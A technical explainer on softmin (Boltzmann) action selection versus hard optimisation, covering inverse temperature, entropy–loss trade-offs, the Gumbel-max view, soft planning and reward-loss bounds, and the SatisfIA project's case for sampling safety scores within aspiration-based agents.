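# Softmin (Boltzmann) action selection instead of hard optimisation: inverse temperature, randomness and safety

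## What softmin action selection is

Softmin action selection is a rule for choosing an artificial agent's actions. The agent has a number for each available action, lower being better, and picks an action at random, with lower-numbered actions more likely to be picked. Physicists call the formula the Boltzmann distribution. Machine-learning researchers usually reverse the sign, so that higher numbers are better, and call it softmax. The alternative, hard optimisation, is to take the action with the best number every time.

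The choice between softmin and hard optimisation matters for AI safety because the scores may be wrong. A program that scores actions for danger will probably leave something out, and an agent that always takes the best-scoring action may exploit the omission. Some researchers would therefore keep the choice partly random. Others object that a random draw will sometimes pick an action that was correctly scored as bad.

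*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent whose goal is an aspiration, a range that certain expected totals should fall within, such as ten pieces of fruit at no more than one euro apiece. Many courses of action meet such a goal equally well, so the agent can use safety criteria to pick among them. It still needs a rule that turns the safety scores into a choice.

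### The rule and an example

Take a warehouse robot that has to bring a crate to a loading dock and can go by four routes. A program gives each route a loss score L(a) for the danger to people nearby: 0 for route A, 0.1 for B, 0.5 for C and 1 for D. Hard optimisation, or argmin, means taking an action with the lowest loss score, so the robot goes by A every time. A softmin policy draws action a with probability

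p(a) = exp(−βL(a)) / Σ exp(−βL(b))

where the sum runs over all available actions b and makes the probabilities add up to one. The number β, which is zero or larger, is the inverse temperature. Many authors write the rule with the temperature 1/β instead, so a high temperature means more randomness. If the agent has a value Q(a) for each action, with higher values better, then putting L(a) = −Q(a) into the formula gives exp(βQ(a)) / Σ exp(βQ(b)), which is softmax. The two are one rule with the sign reversed.

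At β = 2 the four routes get the weights 1, 0.819, 0.368 and 0.135. These add up to 2.322, and dividing each weight by that total gives the middle row of the table. The last two columns give the expected loss, which is the average score of the routes the robot takes, and the entropy, −Σ p ln p, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. Entropy is zero when one action is certain and highest, at ln 4 ≈ 1.39, when all four are equally likely.

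| β | A (loss 0) | B (loss 0.1) | C (loss 0.5) | D (loss 1) | Expected loss | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.40 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 0.431 | 0.353 | 0.158 | 0.058 | 0.17 | 1.19 |
| 10 | 0.727 | 0.268 | 0.005 | 0.00003 | 0.03 | 0.61 |

Raising β from 0 to 10 cuts the expected loss by more than 90% but the entropy by less than 60%. Almost all the remaining randomness is in the choice between A and B, the two routes with nearly the same score.

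### What the inverse temperature controls

Dividing one action's probability by another's cancels the sum, which leaves

p(a) / p(b) = exp(β(L(b) − L(a))).

So when two actions differ in loss by d, the better one is exp(βd) times as likely as the worse. The log-odds are βd, so each unit of difference in loss adds β to the log-odds of the better action. In their textbook section *Exploration and Exploitation*, Poole and Mackworth give the example of two actions two units apart at temperature 1, where the agent picks the worse one about 14% as often as the better. For the robot at β = 10, route A is 2.7 times as likely as B and about 22,000 times as likely as D.

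This ratio depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every loss changes nothing. The lecture slides *Gradient-Bandit Algorithms* (2023) illustrate this by adding 1,000 to every preference. However, multiplying every loss by ten at β = 1 has the same effect as raising β to 10, so a value of β means little unless the scale of the scores is fixed.

At β = 0 the scores have no effect and every action is equally likely. As β grows without limit, the probability concentrates on the lowest-loss action, or is split equally if several actions tie for the lowest loss. (Argmin needs a further rule to break ties.) How fast softmin approaches argmin depends on the gap between the best action and the runner-up. Route B's loss is only 0.1 higher than the best route's, so B still gets 27% of the draws at β = 10, and its share doesn't fall below 1% until around β = 46.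 At every finite β, each action keeps a probability above zero, a property called full support, so a robot that makes enough trips will eventually take route D.

A cruder way to add randomness is ε-greedy choice, which is common in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. The agent takes the best-looking action most of the time but, with a small probability ε, picks uniformly from all of them. Sutton and Barto (1998), in *Reinforcement Learning*, point out that when such an agent doesn't take the best-looking action, it is as likely to pick the worst action as the second best, which may be unsatisfactory where the worst actions are very bad. If ε is set so that the robot goes by A 72.7% of the time, as it does under softmin at β = 10, it goes by D on 9% of trips instead of 0.003%, and its expected loss is 0.145 instead of 0.029.

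### Softmin as argmin with noisy scores

An agent can also produce softmin behaviour by adding fresh, independent random noise to each action's score every time it chooses, then taking the action with the lowest result. The choices follow the softmin probabilities exactly if the noise is −G/β, where G is drawn from the standard Gumbel distribution. A computer can generate G by drawing U uniformly between 0 and 1 and calculating −ln(−ln U). A softmin agent therefore behaves like an argmin agent that minimises L(a) − G/β instead of L(a).

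Huijben, Kool and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity*, explain why this works through a race. Suppose an average of eight students and two professors an hour visit a scientific poster at random times. The chance that the first visitor is a student is 8/(8 + 2), or 80%. Now let each action be a group with arrival rate exp(−βL(a)). The chance that a given action arrives first is its rate divided by the sum of the rates, which is the softmin formula. The waiting times are exponentially distributed, and minus the logarithm of a standard exponential variable is a Gumbel variable, so the first action to arrive is also the one with the lowest noisy loss.

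*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, a 2026 paper by Pitis, cites John Yellott's 1977 proof that Gumbel noise is the only kind that keeps the odds between two options the same whatever else is on offer, as softmax does. The result applies when there are three or more options, with independent noise of the same kind on each. Gaussian noise would also make the agent's choices random, but according to *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), the choice probabilities would have no closed formula.

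Seen this way, β is a level of precision. The noise on each loss has a standard deviation of about 1.28/β, which is 0.64 at β = 2 and 0.13 at β = 10. At β = 10, the noise is slightly larger than the gap between A and B and much smaller than the gap between A and D, which matches the table. The noise also has a long tail on the side that makes an action look better than it is. Errors in a real safety score need not look like Gumbel noise. An oversight in the scoring program gives the same wrong number on every trip, whereas the noise in softmin changes with each draw.

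### Starting from a reference distribution

The softmin policy is also the solution to an optimisation problem. Of all the ways to spread probability over the actions, it is the one that makes expected loss minus entropy/β as small as possible. For the robot at β = 2 this quantity is 0 under argmin, −0.29 under a uniform draw and −0.42 under softmin. In effect the agent accepts some loss in exchange for spread, and 1/β is the rate of exchange. (Pitis reaches the same formula from axioms about choice, which is a separate argument for it.)

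Rewarding entropy amounts to treating the uniform draw as the natural starting point, and often it is not. A warehouse may have years of records of how experienced drivers move crates, and those habits could serve as a reference distribution π0: a distribution over actions that people trust or take as normal. The usual measure of how far a policy p departs from it is the KL divergence, Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/π0(a)), which is zero when the two agree and grows as p puts weight on actions that are rare under π0. Minimising expected loss plus KL divergence/β gives

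p(a) ∝ π0(a) exp(−βL(a))

where ∝ means "proportional to". With a uniform π0 this is ordinary softmin. Suppose instead that the drivers choose A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. At β = 2 the robot then goes by A on 15% of trips, B on 72%, C on 11% and D on 2%. Route A has the better score, but the drivers' habits outweigh a gap of 0.1. At β = 0 the robot simply copies the drivers, and a route they never take keeps probability zero at every finite β, so full support now depends on π0. Pitis describes this as the most common form in practice. One of its uses is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method for training language models on people's judgements of their answers.

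### Choices that lead to further choices

So far the robot has made a single choice, but most agents make many in a row. A state is the situation the agent is in, and a policy gives the probability of each action in each state. After each step the agent receives a reward. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ to the power t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected total of discounted rewards from taking action a in state s, and it depends on how the agent acts afterwards.

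That last dependence allows two different agents to go by the name of softmax. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define both. The first, which they call Boltzmann-rational, works out the ordinary optimal action values and applies softmax to them at each step. There is a mismatch in this: the values assume perfect choices later on, and the agent will not make them. The second kind of agent does soft planning. It computes its values on the assumption that its later choices will also be softmax, and it counts the entropy of those choices as worth something. Its values satisfy the soft Bellman equation,

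Qsoft(s, a) = E[ R + γ · (1/β) · ln Σ exp(β Qsoft(s′, a′)) ]

where R is the reward for the step, s′ is the state that comes next, the sum runs over the actions a′ available there, and E is the average over what might happen. In the ordinary version the highest action value in s′ stands in place of the logarithm term. The logarithm term equals the average value of the softmax choice in s′ plus its entropy divided by β, and it therefore grows with the number of good options there.

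Boltzmann-rational agents and soft planners can favour different actions even when the rewards and β are the same. Suppose a left-hand door leads to a room with one exit worth 1, and a right-hand door leads to a room with ten exits worth 0.9 each, with no discounting. The ordinary values of the doors are 1 and 0.9, so at β = 10 a Boltzmann-rational agent goes left 73% of the time. Under soft planning the right-hand door is worth 0.9 + (ln 10)/10, or 1.13, and the agent goes right 79% of the time. Once β passes 23, the soft planner also favours the left-hand door. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Boltzmann Exploration* (2024) gives the general result that, at a low enough temperature, soft values keep any strict ordering of the ordinary values. Above that temperature, a claim about "softmax agents" may be true of one kind of agent and false of the other.

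Planning with softmax choices but no entropy term can produce more than one solution for the values. Asadi and Littman (2016), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, built a decision problem with two states and a discount factor of 0.98 in which the equation for the values has two solutions over a range of β. They ran SARSA, which updates its estimates from the actions the agent actually takes, at β = 16.55, and the estimates moved between the two solutions without settling. The soft Bellman equation, which includes the entropy term, has exactly one solution whenever the discount factor is below 1, because its logarithm term never changes by more than the largest change in the values that go into it.

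### Origins

Ludwig Boltzmann used the formula in 1868, and J. Willard Gibbs made it standard with a textbook in 1902. In their work, L is the energy of a physical state and the temperature is physical temperature. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived a choice rule from the principle that the odds between two options should not depend on what else is available. His rule gives each option a positive weight and makes its probability proportional to that weight; softmax is the case where the weight is exponential in value. Pitis traces the soft Bellman equation to the economist John Rust's 1987 econometric study of when to replace bus engines, well before reinforcement learning adopted it. Sutton and Barto credit the name softmax to John Bridle, in 1990. Reinforcement learning first used the rule for exploration, in which the agent tries actions whose value it does not yet know well.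 A common practice is to lower the temperature step by step during training, so the randomness is temporary. An agent that uses softmin for safety would keep the randomness after training, when it has nothing left to learn from a bad route.

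## How much reward a given inverse temperature gives up

Keeping action selection random after training raises the expected loss, because the policy sometimes picks a worse action. If the scores are correct, L(a) is the true average loss from action a, and the reward loss is the softmin policy's expected loss minus the loss of the best action. For the warehouse robot, whose best route scores 0, the reward loss is 0.17 at β = 2 and 0.03 at β = 10. With a different set of actions, the reward loss at β = 10 can be more than thirty times larger.

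### Softmin is the cheapest way to be random

No policy with the same entropy has a lower expected loss than softmin. To prove this, write pβ for the softmin policy, Z for the sum Σ exp(−βL(b)) in its formula, H(p) for the entropy of any policy p, and L̄(p) for its expected loss. Taking logarithms in the softmin formula gives L(a) = −(ln pβ(a) + ln Z)/β. Averaging this over p and subtracting H(p)/β gives

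L̄(p) − H(p)/β = KL(p ‖ pβ)/β − (ln Z)/β

where KL(p ‖ pβ) is the KL divergence of p from the softmin policy. The last term is the same for every p. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when p equals pβ, so softmin is the one policy that makes expected loss minus entropy/β as small as possible. If p has the same entropy as pβ, the entropy terms cancel when the two are compared, and the expected loss of p is higher by exactly KL(p ‖ pβ)/β.

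At β = 10, the robot's softmin policy has an entropy of 0.61 and an expected loss of 0.029. An ε-greedy robot with the same entropy takes route A on 84% of trips and each of the other three on about 5%. Its expected loss is 0.084, nearly three times as high, because it takes the two worst routes on two thirds of its detours.

*On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory* (2017) presents this result with the sign reversed, as an argmax with an entropy bonus. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) gives a geometric version. Among distributions with some other fixed entropy, the one closest in KL divergence to a given softmax distribution is the same softmax at a different temperature. Mattei and Loureiro trace the physicists' form, which maximises entropy at a fixed average energy, to Boltzmann's work of 1885.

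### How fast the loss falls as β rises

Raising β slightly changes each action's probability at the rate

dp(a)/dβ = p(a) · (L̄ − L(a)).

As β increases, an action gains probability while its loss is below the current average and loses probability once its loss is above it. This is why route B's share rises and then falls in the robot's table. B gains probability until the average loss drops to B's own loss of 0.1, at a β of about 3.4. After that, B loses probability to A.

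Multiplying each rate by L(a) and adding up gives the rate of change of the expected loss, which is L̄² − Σ p(a)L(a)². That is minus the variance of the loss under the policy:

dL̄/dβ = −Var(L).

For the robot, this variance is 0.155 at β = 0, 0.072 at β = 2 and 0.003 at β = 10. So raising β from 2 to 2.1 cuts the expected loss by about 0.007, and raising it from 10 to 10.1 cuts the loss by about 0.0003. The loss stops falling only when the variance reaches zero, that is, when every action the policy still takes has the same score.

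Mattei and Loureiro also show that entropy falls at the rate β · Var(L) as β rises. Dividing the rate at which expected loss falls by this rate cancels the variance and leaves 1/β, which is the slope of the frontier between loss and entropy, the curve that gives the lowest possible expected loss at each level of entropy. At β = 10, a small increase in entropy raises the expected loss by a tenth of that increase, and at β = 2 by half.

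The frontier therefore gets steeper as entropy rises. At the argmin end the slope is close to zero, so adding a little randomness barely raises the expected loss. At the uniform end the slope grows without limit, so giving up a little entropy greatly reduces the loss. Going from β = 0 to β = 2 lowers the robot's entropy by 14% and its expected loss by 57%. A designer who wants some randomness, for whatever purpose, has little reason to work near the uniform end.

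### The bound ln|A|/β and the number of actions

Argmin has zero entropy and the lowest possible loss, Lmin. Softmin does at least as well as argmin on expected loss minus entropy/β, which means that L̄ − H/β is at most Lmin. Entropy is never more than ln|A|, where |A| is the number of actions, so

L̄ − Lmin ≤ H/β ≤ ln|A|/β.

*Inference on Optimal Policy Values and Other Irregular Functionals via Softmax Smoothing* (2025) proves the same bound for the softmax-weighted average of a list of values. For the robot, the bound is 0.69 at β = 2 and 0.14 at β = 10, but the actual losses are 0.17 and 0.03, so the bound is four to five times too high. No choice of scores makes it exact. With four actions, the largest possible reward loss is about 0.60/β, which occurs when the three inferior actions all score about 1.6/β above the best one. The bound is relatively tighter with more actions. With a million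 inferior actions, the largest possible loss is about 10.5/β and the bound is 13.8/β.

The bound ln|A|/β also limits a different quantity, the amount by which the "soft minimum" −(ln Z)/β falls below the smallest loss. *Planning in entropy-regularized Markov decision processes and games* (Grill, Domingues and colleagues, 2019) uses the equivalent for maximisation, the log-sum-exp, as a smooth approximation to the maximum with an error of at most ln|A|/β. For the robot at β = 2, the soft minimum is −0.42, although no route has a loss below 0. An agent that plans with soft values is therefore not forecasting the loss it will incur.

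Many bad actions can together outweigh a good one, even though the number of actions enters the bound only through its logarithm. Suppose one action has a loss of 0 and a million others each have a loss of 1. At β = 10, the good action is about 22,000 times as likely as any particular bad one. But the bad ones have a combined weight of 1,000,000 × exp(−10), or 45.4, against a weight of 1 for the good action. Softmin therefore chooses a bad action 98% of the time, and the expected loss is 0.98.

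A modest increase in β fixes this. The share of bad draws falls to 50% at β = 13.8, which is ln 1,000,000, and to 1% at β = 18.4. In general, n actions that are worse by d take half the draws when β = ln(n)/d. *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives a more general bound. The distance between a softmax distribution and always choosing the best option is at most 2(n−1)exp(−βd), where n here is the total number of options and d is the gap between the best and second-best. To guarantee a sharp choice in the worst case, β has to grow with the logarithm of n.

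An agent whose β was right for a hundred actions can behave almost at random when it has a million. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković and colleagues (2024) prove that if the temperature is fixed and all scores stay within a fixed range, the probability of every option shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of options, n, grows. The paper is about attention, in which a neural network uses softmax to weight the parts of its input, but the formula is the same. They also trained a small network to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. It concentrated its weight on the right item at that size, but the weights drifted towards uniform as the set was repeatedly doubled.

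The bound depends on how many bad actions there are for each good one. If k actions tie for best, softmin can be compared with a policy that chooses evenly among those k, which does as well as argmin, and the bound improves to ln(|A|/k)/β. Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, derives a bound of this form for sequences of choices and ran a test with 100,000 actions, 1 to 15 of them optimal. Training with an entropy bonus beat training without one when 10 or 15 actions were optimal, but gave no gain when very few were.

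If the policy starts from a reference distribution π0 and the best action is a*, the same argument gives a bound of ln(1/π0(a*))/β, which doesn't depend directly on the number of actions. Suppose π0 puts 10% on the good action and shares the other 90% among the million bad ones. At β = 10, the bad actions then make up 0.04% of the draws instead of 98%.

### Repeated decisions

An agent that chooses many times pays at every choice. The one-step argument carries over to soft planners, because a soft planner's policy maximises the expected total reward plus 1/β times the total entropy, with the same discounting for both. Each step contributes at most ln|A| of entropy, and the discount weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1−γ). The reward loss is therefore at most

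ln|A| / (β(1−γ)).

With γ = 0.99, the extra factor is 100. For four actions and β = 10, the bound is then 13.9. The highest possible total is 100 if no step gives a reward above 1.

Pitis includes a short proof that a soft planner's actual return, with the entropy bonus left out, never falls as β rises. Take a hot policy and a cold one, where the cold one has the higher β. Each is the best policy for its own temperature, so neither can gain by switching to the other:

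- at the hot temperature, the hot policy's advantage in entropy, multiplied by the hot temperature, is at least as large as the cold policy's advantage in return;
- at the cold temperature, the cold policy's advantage in return is at least as large as the hot policy's advantage in entropy, multiplied by the cold temperature.

Both lines can hold only if the hot policy has at least as much entropy as the cold one. The second line then implies that the cold policy's return is at least as high as the hot policy's. The proof doesn't use the formula for entropy, and Pitis notes that it works for any convex regulariser.

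The proof requires each policy to be optimal for its own temperature. Boltzmann-rational agents, which apply softmax to the ordinary optimal values, do not meet that condition, and their return can fall as β rises. Suppose a right-hand door leads to a certain reward of 0.9, and a left-hand door leads to a room with one exit worth 1 and a thousand exits worth 0. The ordinary values are 0.9 for the right door and 1 for the left. At β = 0, a Boltzmann-rational agent picks a door at random and expects 0.45. At β = 4 it expects only 0.39, because it goes left more often and still nearly always picks a worthless exit. By β = 10 it expects 0.94. A soft planner's return keeps rising with β but starts much lower. At β = 4 it expects 0.08, because it values having 1,001 exits to choose from and so goes left 97% of the time.

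Entropy can also rise with β when an agent applies the temperature separately at each step. Language models usually work this way, applying the user's temperature setting to each token (a word or piece of a word) in turn. Mattei and Loureiro built a toy model that writes two binary tokens. The first is 1 with probability 0.51. After a 1, the second token is close to a coin toss, and after a 0 it is almost certain. As β increases, the entropy of the two-token text falls, rises, then falls again. It rises because a higher β favours a first token of 1, which makes the second token harder to predict. Mattei and Loureiro leave open whether the effect is large in real language models.

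A language model makes a long series of choices, each from a huge number of actions. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, put the vocabulary at about 150,000 tokens, of which very few make sense at any point. If the model picks a senseless token with probability ε at each step, a text of T tokens contains none with probability (1−ε)^T. When ε is 0.1%, that probability is 60% for 512 tokens and 0.03% for 8,192.

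Huang and colleagues tested whether answer length matters in practice by training a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with and without an entropy bonus. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, the strongest bonus lowered accuracy by 30 percentage points when answers were limited to 32 tokens. When the limit was 512 tokens, it lowered accuracy by 64 points, the model's entire gain from training. On competition mathematics, mild bonuses helped at a limit of 512 tokens, but every bonus hurt at limits of 4,096 tokens or more. The bonus affects what the model learns as well as how randomly it answers, so these figures don't isolate the reward lost to random sampling, but they fit the prediction that this loss grows with length.

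*No Free Lunch* (2025) reports a formula that Cui and colleagues fitted to training runs without such a bonus, R = −a·exp(H) + b, where R is performance and H is the average entropy per token. As on the theoretical frontier, each further unit of entropy goes with a larger drop in performance than the one before. The fit is weak evidence about cause, because the model is learning and becoming more decisive at the same time. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) attributes the fall in entropy mainly to tokens that turned out better than expected. Most of these tokens were already likely, and training makes them more likely still.

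### Exponential rates when the problem is fixed

The bound ln|A|/β halves when β doubles, but in any one problem the reward loss eventually shrinks much faster. When β is large and the robot doesn't take the best route, it almost always takes route B, whose reward is 0.1 lower, so its reward loss is close to 0.1 × exp(−0.1β). At β = 46 the loss is about 0.001, compared with a bound of 0.03. At β = 100 it is about 0.000005, compared with a bound of 0.014.

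Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, prove that the same happens in repeated decisions with soft planning. Let Δ be the smallest gap, over all states, between the value of the best action and that of the best action that is not optimal. Their upper bound on the reward loss is a constant times

exp(−Δ(β−1)) · β^c

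where, for a uniform reference policy and a single best action in each state, c is ln|A|/(1−γ). They also prove a lower bound with the same exponential and a different power of β. So the exponential rate is exactly Δ, and no cleverer analysis could find a faster one.

Their proof follows the policy as β rises from zero. Each action's probability changes at a rate equal to its current probability times its advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. This is the many-step version of the rule that actions with below-average loss gain probability. The variance formula also extends to many steps. The return rises with β at a rate equal to the variance of the action values, totalled with discounting over the states the agent visits. Müller and Cayci first prove that the gap between the advantages and their optimal values shrinks at a rate of 1/β. Adding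 up these gaps as β rises produces the factor β^c, and the advantages themselves produce the exponential.

The factor β^c can be enormous. With four actions and γ = 0.99, c is about 139. If Δ is 0.1, exp(−Δ(β−1)) · β^c stays above 1 until β reaches about 13,000. The actual loss may fall at a much smaller β, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee below 13,000, so the cruder bound ln|A|/(β(1−γ)) is more useful there.

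The two bounds are compatible. The exponential rate holds for a fixed problem as β grows, while the linear bound covers every problem at a fixed β, including those with gaps of about 1/β, where softmin does worst. When the gaps are smaller, a wrong choice loses little, and when they are larger, softmin mostly chooses correctly unless there are very many bad actions. A near-tie somewhere in the problem makes Δ tiny and slows the final approach to the optimum, but the loss remaining by then is also tiny.

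### Three things called variability

People who call a softmin agent "more variable" may mean the entropy of its actions, the variance of the score under its policy, or the variance of the outcome. Entropy depends only on the action probabilities. The variance of the score, Var(L), depends on both the probabilities and the scores, and determines how fast the loss falls as β increases. The variance of the outcome also includes randomness that no policy controls.

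Entropy and the variance of the score need not move together. In the example with a million bad actions, raising β from 10 to 13.8 cuts the entropy from 13.6 to 7.6. The variance rises from 0.02 to 0.25, because the agent goes from nearly always picking a bad action to doing so half the time.

The law of total variance connects the score to the outcome. Let Y be the loss that actually occurs, which averages L(a) when the agent takes action a. Then

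Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | a)] + Var(L).

The first term is the variance that remains once the action is known, averaged over the actions the policy takes. The second is the variance that the random choice of action adds. The robot's choice of route adds 0.072 to the variance of each trip's loss at β = 2, 0.003 at β = 10, and nothing under argmin. Over 100 separate trips at β = 2, the total loss has an expected value of 17.3, and the choice of routes alone would give it a standard deviation of 2.7.

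In the table below, a loss of "0 or 1" means that the two values are equally likely. Where there are several routes, the agent is equally likely to pick each one.

| Case | Entropy of actions | Variance of score | Variance of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four routes, each with a certain loss of 0 | 1.39 | 0 | 0 |
| One route, with a loss of 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Two routes, each with a loss of 0 or 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.25 |
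| Two routes, one with a certain loss of 0 and one with a certain loss of 1 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the first row, the action entropy is at its maximum for four actions, but the result is always the same. In the second row, the agent's choice of action is perfectly predictable, but its results vary.

Random choice can make outcomes less variable if it sometimes selects an action with a more predictable loss. Suppose the best route has a loss of 0 or 1 with equal probability, for an average of 0.5, and the alternative has a certain loss of 0.6. Argmin always takes the best route, and the variance of the loss is 0.25. Softmin at β = 10 takes the alternative 27% of the time, which lowers the variance to 0.18 and raises the expected loss by 0.03. If the best route were the one with a certain loss, the same randomness would raise the variance.

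Over several steps, the states that the actions lead to matter more than the actions themselves. *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning* (Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor, 2021) gives an example with three actions, two of which lead to the same next state and the third to a different one. Choosing uniformly maximises the entropy of the actions, at 1.10 nats, but sends the agent to the shared state two times in three. The entropy of the next state is then 0.64 nats, compared with 0.69 for an even split between the two states. The paper proposes rewarding the entropy of the next state instead, so that an agent gets no extra reward for choosing at random between actions that do the same thing.

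## The view that safety scores should be sampled from, not minimised

The losses calculated so far assume that the scores are correct. Jobst Heitzig and his collaborators expect safety scores to be wrong, so they want to keep action selection random. Heitzig leads SatisfIA, a research project at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. SatisfIA's agents try to meet aspirations, such as keeping an expected total within a range, instead of maximising anything.

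The group argues that a designer who combines every safety criterion into one loss score has only written another objective function. An agent that strictly minimises this score can do any amount of damage in the respects the designer forgot. The group therefore advises against strictly minimising any safety score, including its own, and suggests sampling actions with softmin instead.

Dima and colleagues add that choosing at random among adequate actions can itself be a safety measure, because "a random action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way". They argue by analogy with quantilizers, agents that pick actions at random from the best-scoring part of a trusted distribution.

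Suppose 10,000 actions would all meet the goal, but one of them would do serious harm that the safety score doesn't capture. If that action has the lowest loss, argmin always picks it, while a uniform draw picks it once in 10,000 draws on average. A softmin policy whose most likely action is 100 times as likely as its least likely one picks it on at most 1% of draws. Unlike the uniform draw, softmin also makes actions less likely when the score does capture their danger.

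The argument holds only if harmful actions are rare among the adequate ones. Heitzig concedes that they may not be, and gives this as his reason for using safety scores at all instead of choosing uniformly. If 1,000 of the 10,000 actions are harmful and the score misses all of them, a uniform draw does harm 10% of the time, and softmin does harm more often if the harmful actions score well. Even if the chance of harm is only one in 10,000 per decision, an agent that makes 1,000 such decisions has nearly a 10% chance of doing harm at least once.

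### How the agent meets its goal

Random choice is only useful if there are many adequate actions to choose from. A maximisation goal typically leaves one policy, or a few that are roughly equivalent. *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* instead sets the goal of making the expected total of some quantity, such as the household's stock of apples, equal to a given number. More of the quantity need not be better. A satisficing agent, by contrast, accepts any expected total above a threshold, so it may still maximise.

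Such a goal constrains the policy surprisingly little. The space of possible policies has one dimension for each probability the designer can set independently. Fixing the expected total typically removes only one of these dimensions, and allowing a range of totals removes none.

Before it acts, the agent calculates the lowest and highest expected totals it could still reach from each state, and the same for each action in that state. These are the feasibility intervals. It then repeats four steps, where E is its current aspiration:

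1. Give every action its own aspiration. This is E if E lies inside the action's feasibility interval, and otherwise the nearest end of the interval.
2. Draw an under-achieving candidate a− from the actions whose aspiration is at most E, and an over-achieving candidate a+ from those whose aspiration is at least E. The project suggests drawing both by softmin, independently.
3. Take a+ with probability p = (E − E(a−)) / (E(a+) − E(a−)), and otherwise take a−. If both candidates have the aspiration E, toss a coin.
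4. Observe the new state. Set the new aspiration at the same relative position in that state's interval as the action's aspiration had in the action's interval.

Suppose an agent at home wants 2.5 apples on average. The market sells packs of three, and the agent can buy one pack or two. Walking always gets it there, so the interval for the expected number of apples is 3 to 6. The bus arrives before closing time on two days out of three, so its interval is 2 to 4. Staying at home gives 0. The aspirations are therefore 3 for walking, 2.5 for the bus and 0 for staying.

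If the agent draws staying and walking as its candidates, p is 2.5/3, so it walks five times out of six, buys one pack each time, and averages 2.5 apples. If it draws staying and the bus, p is 1, because the bus has an aspiration of 2.5. That is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, so an agent that reaches the market aims a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, at 3.75 apples. It buys two packs a quarter of the time and one pack otherwise. Since it reaches the market on two days out of three, the average is again 2.5.

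*Aspiration-based designs 2* proves that this always works. If the agent's world model predicts the effects of actions correctly, and the initial aspiration lies in the initial feasibility interval, then the expected total equals the aspiration. The proof goes backwards from the end of the task and needs two facts:

- The choice of p makes the average of the two candidates' aspirations equal to E.
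- The ends of an action's interval are averages, over the possible next states, of the change in the quantity plus the corresponding end of the next state's interval. So if the agent aims a fraction λ of the way up each next interval, the average comes out a fraction λ of the way up the action's interval, which is where its aspiration was.

The proof places no other condition on how the agent picks the two candidates. The inverse temperature β can be zero or very large without changing the expected total, because softmin only orders candidates for a mixture that already meets the goal. However, softmin's randomness does raise the expected safety loss, which makes the agent's choices less safe on average if the safety score is right.

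However, the theorem covers only the average. *Aspiration-based designs 2* gives the example of an agent that has to restore the Earth's pre-industrial temperature. It could meet the goal by randomising, with carefully chosen odds, between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The four steps are meant to avoid such extremes but don't rule them out. When the agent takes an action whose interval does not contain E, it behaves like a maximiser or a minimiser from then on. This happens to the agent that walks to the market and must then buy the smallest amount on sale. One remedy is to compute the intervals from two policies more moderate than the maximiser's and the minimiser's.

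Dima and colleagues extend the method to goals about several quantities. For d quantities, the aspiration is a d-dimensional region, and the agent uses d + 1 reference policies in place of the maximiser and the minimiser. It draws one candidate from all actions, and one from each of d + 1 smaller sets of actions that can pull the expected totals back in a particular direction. It then mixes the candidates to meet the goal while giving the one drawn from all actions the highest possible probability. Dima and colleagues suggest making each draw with the softmin formula exp(−β Σ αj gj(a)), where the gj are the safety criteria and the αj their weights.

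### What the scores measure

Some of the project's scores concern how well the agent meets its goal. The squared deviation of aspiration is

SDA(a) = (E(a) − E)² / (width of the state's feasibility interval)².

A low SDA tends to keep the actual total close to its expected value. Suppose the agent has one day left, still needs five apples, and can harvest up to six. If it draws 3 and 6 as its candidates, it harvests six with probability 2/3 and three with probability 1/3. The average is five, but the agent is always one apple over or two short, and the variance is 2. Drawing 5 for both candidates would give exactly five apples. Softmin on SDA makes this exact choice more likely but not certain.

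Strictly minimising SDA would remove this variance, but the project team gives two reasons not to. Few actions may have the minimum SDA, particularly near the end of a task, which leaves few to choose from using safety criteria. Many team members also have the intuition that randomness tends to make an agent safer.

Two simple safety scores are meant to discourage extreme behaviour. The squared extremity of aspiration (SEA) is 0 when an action's aspiration lies in the middle of its feasibility interval and 1 when it lies at either end. The squared extremity of Delta (SED) does the same for the action's immediate effect, relative to those of all other available actions. Neither score considers what the agent will do later.

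Disordering potential looks further ahead. It is the highest entropy that the agent could give to the future course of events if it tried, or if an internal fault made it behave that way. Dima and colleagues compute it from

H(s, a) = E[ −ln P(s′ | s, a) + H(s′) ] and H(s) = ln Σ exp(H(s, a)),

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and H is zero once the task has ended. This is the soft Bellman equation with β = 1, no discounting, and the unpredictability of each step as the reward. In a world without chance, H(s) is the logarithm of the number of action sequences still open to the agent. A room with ten exits therefore scores 2.3 and a room with one exit scores 0. A soft planner counts those extra exits as an advantage, while an agent with disordering potential as its loss tends to avoid the room that has them.

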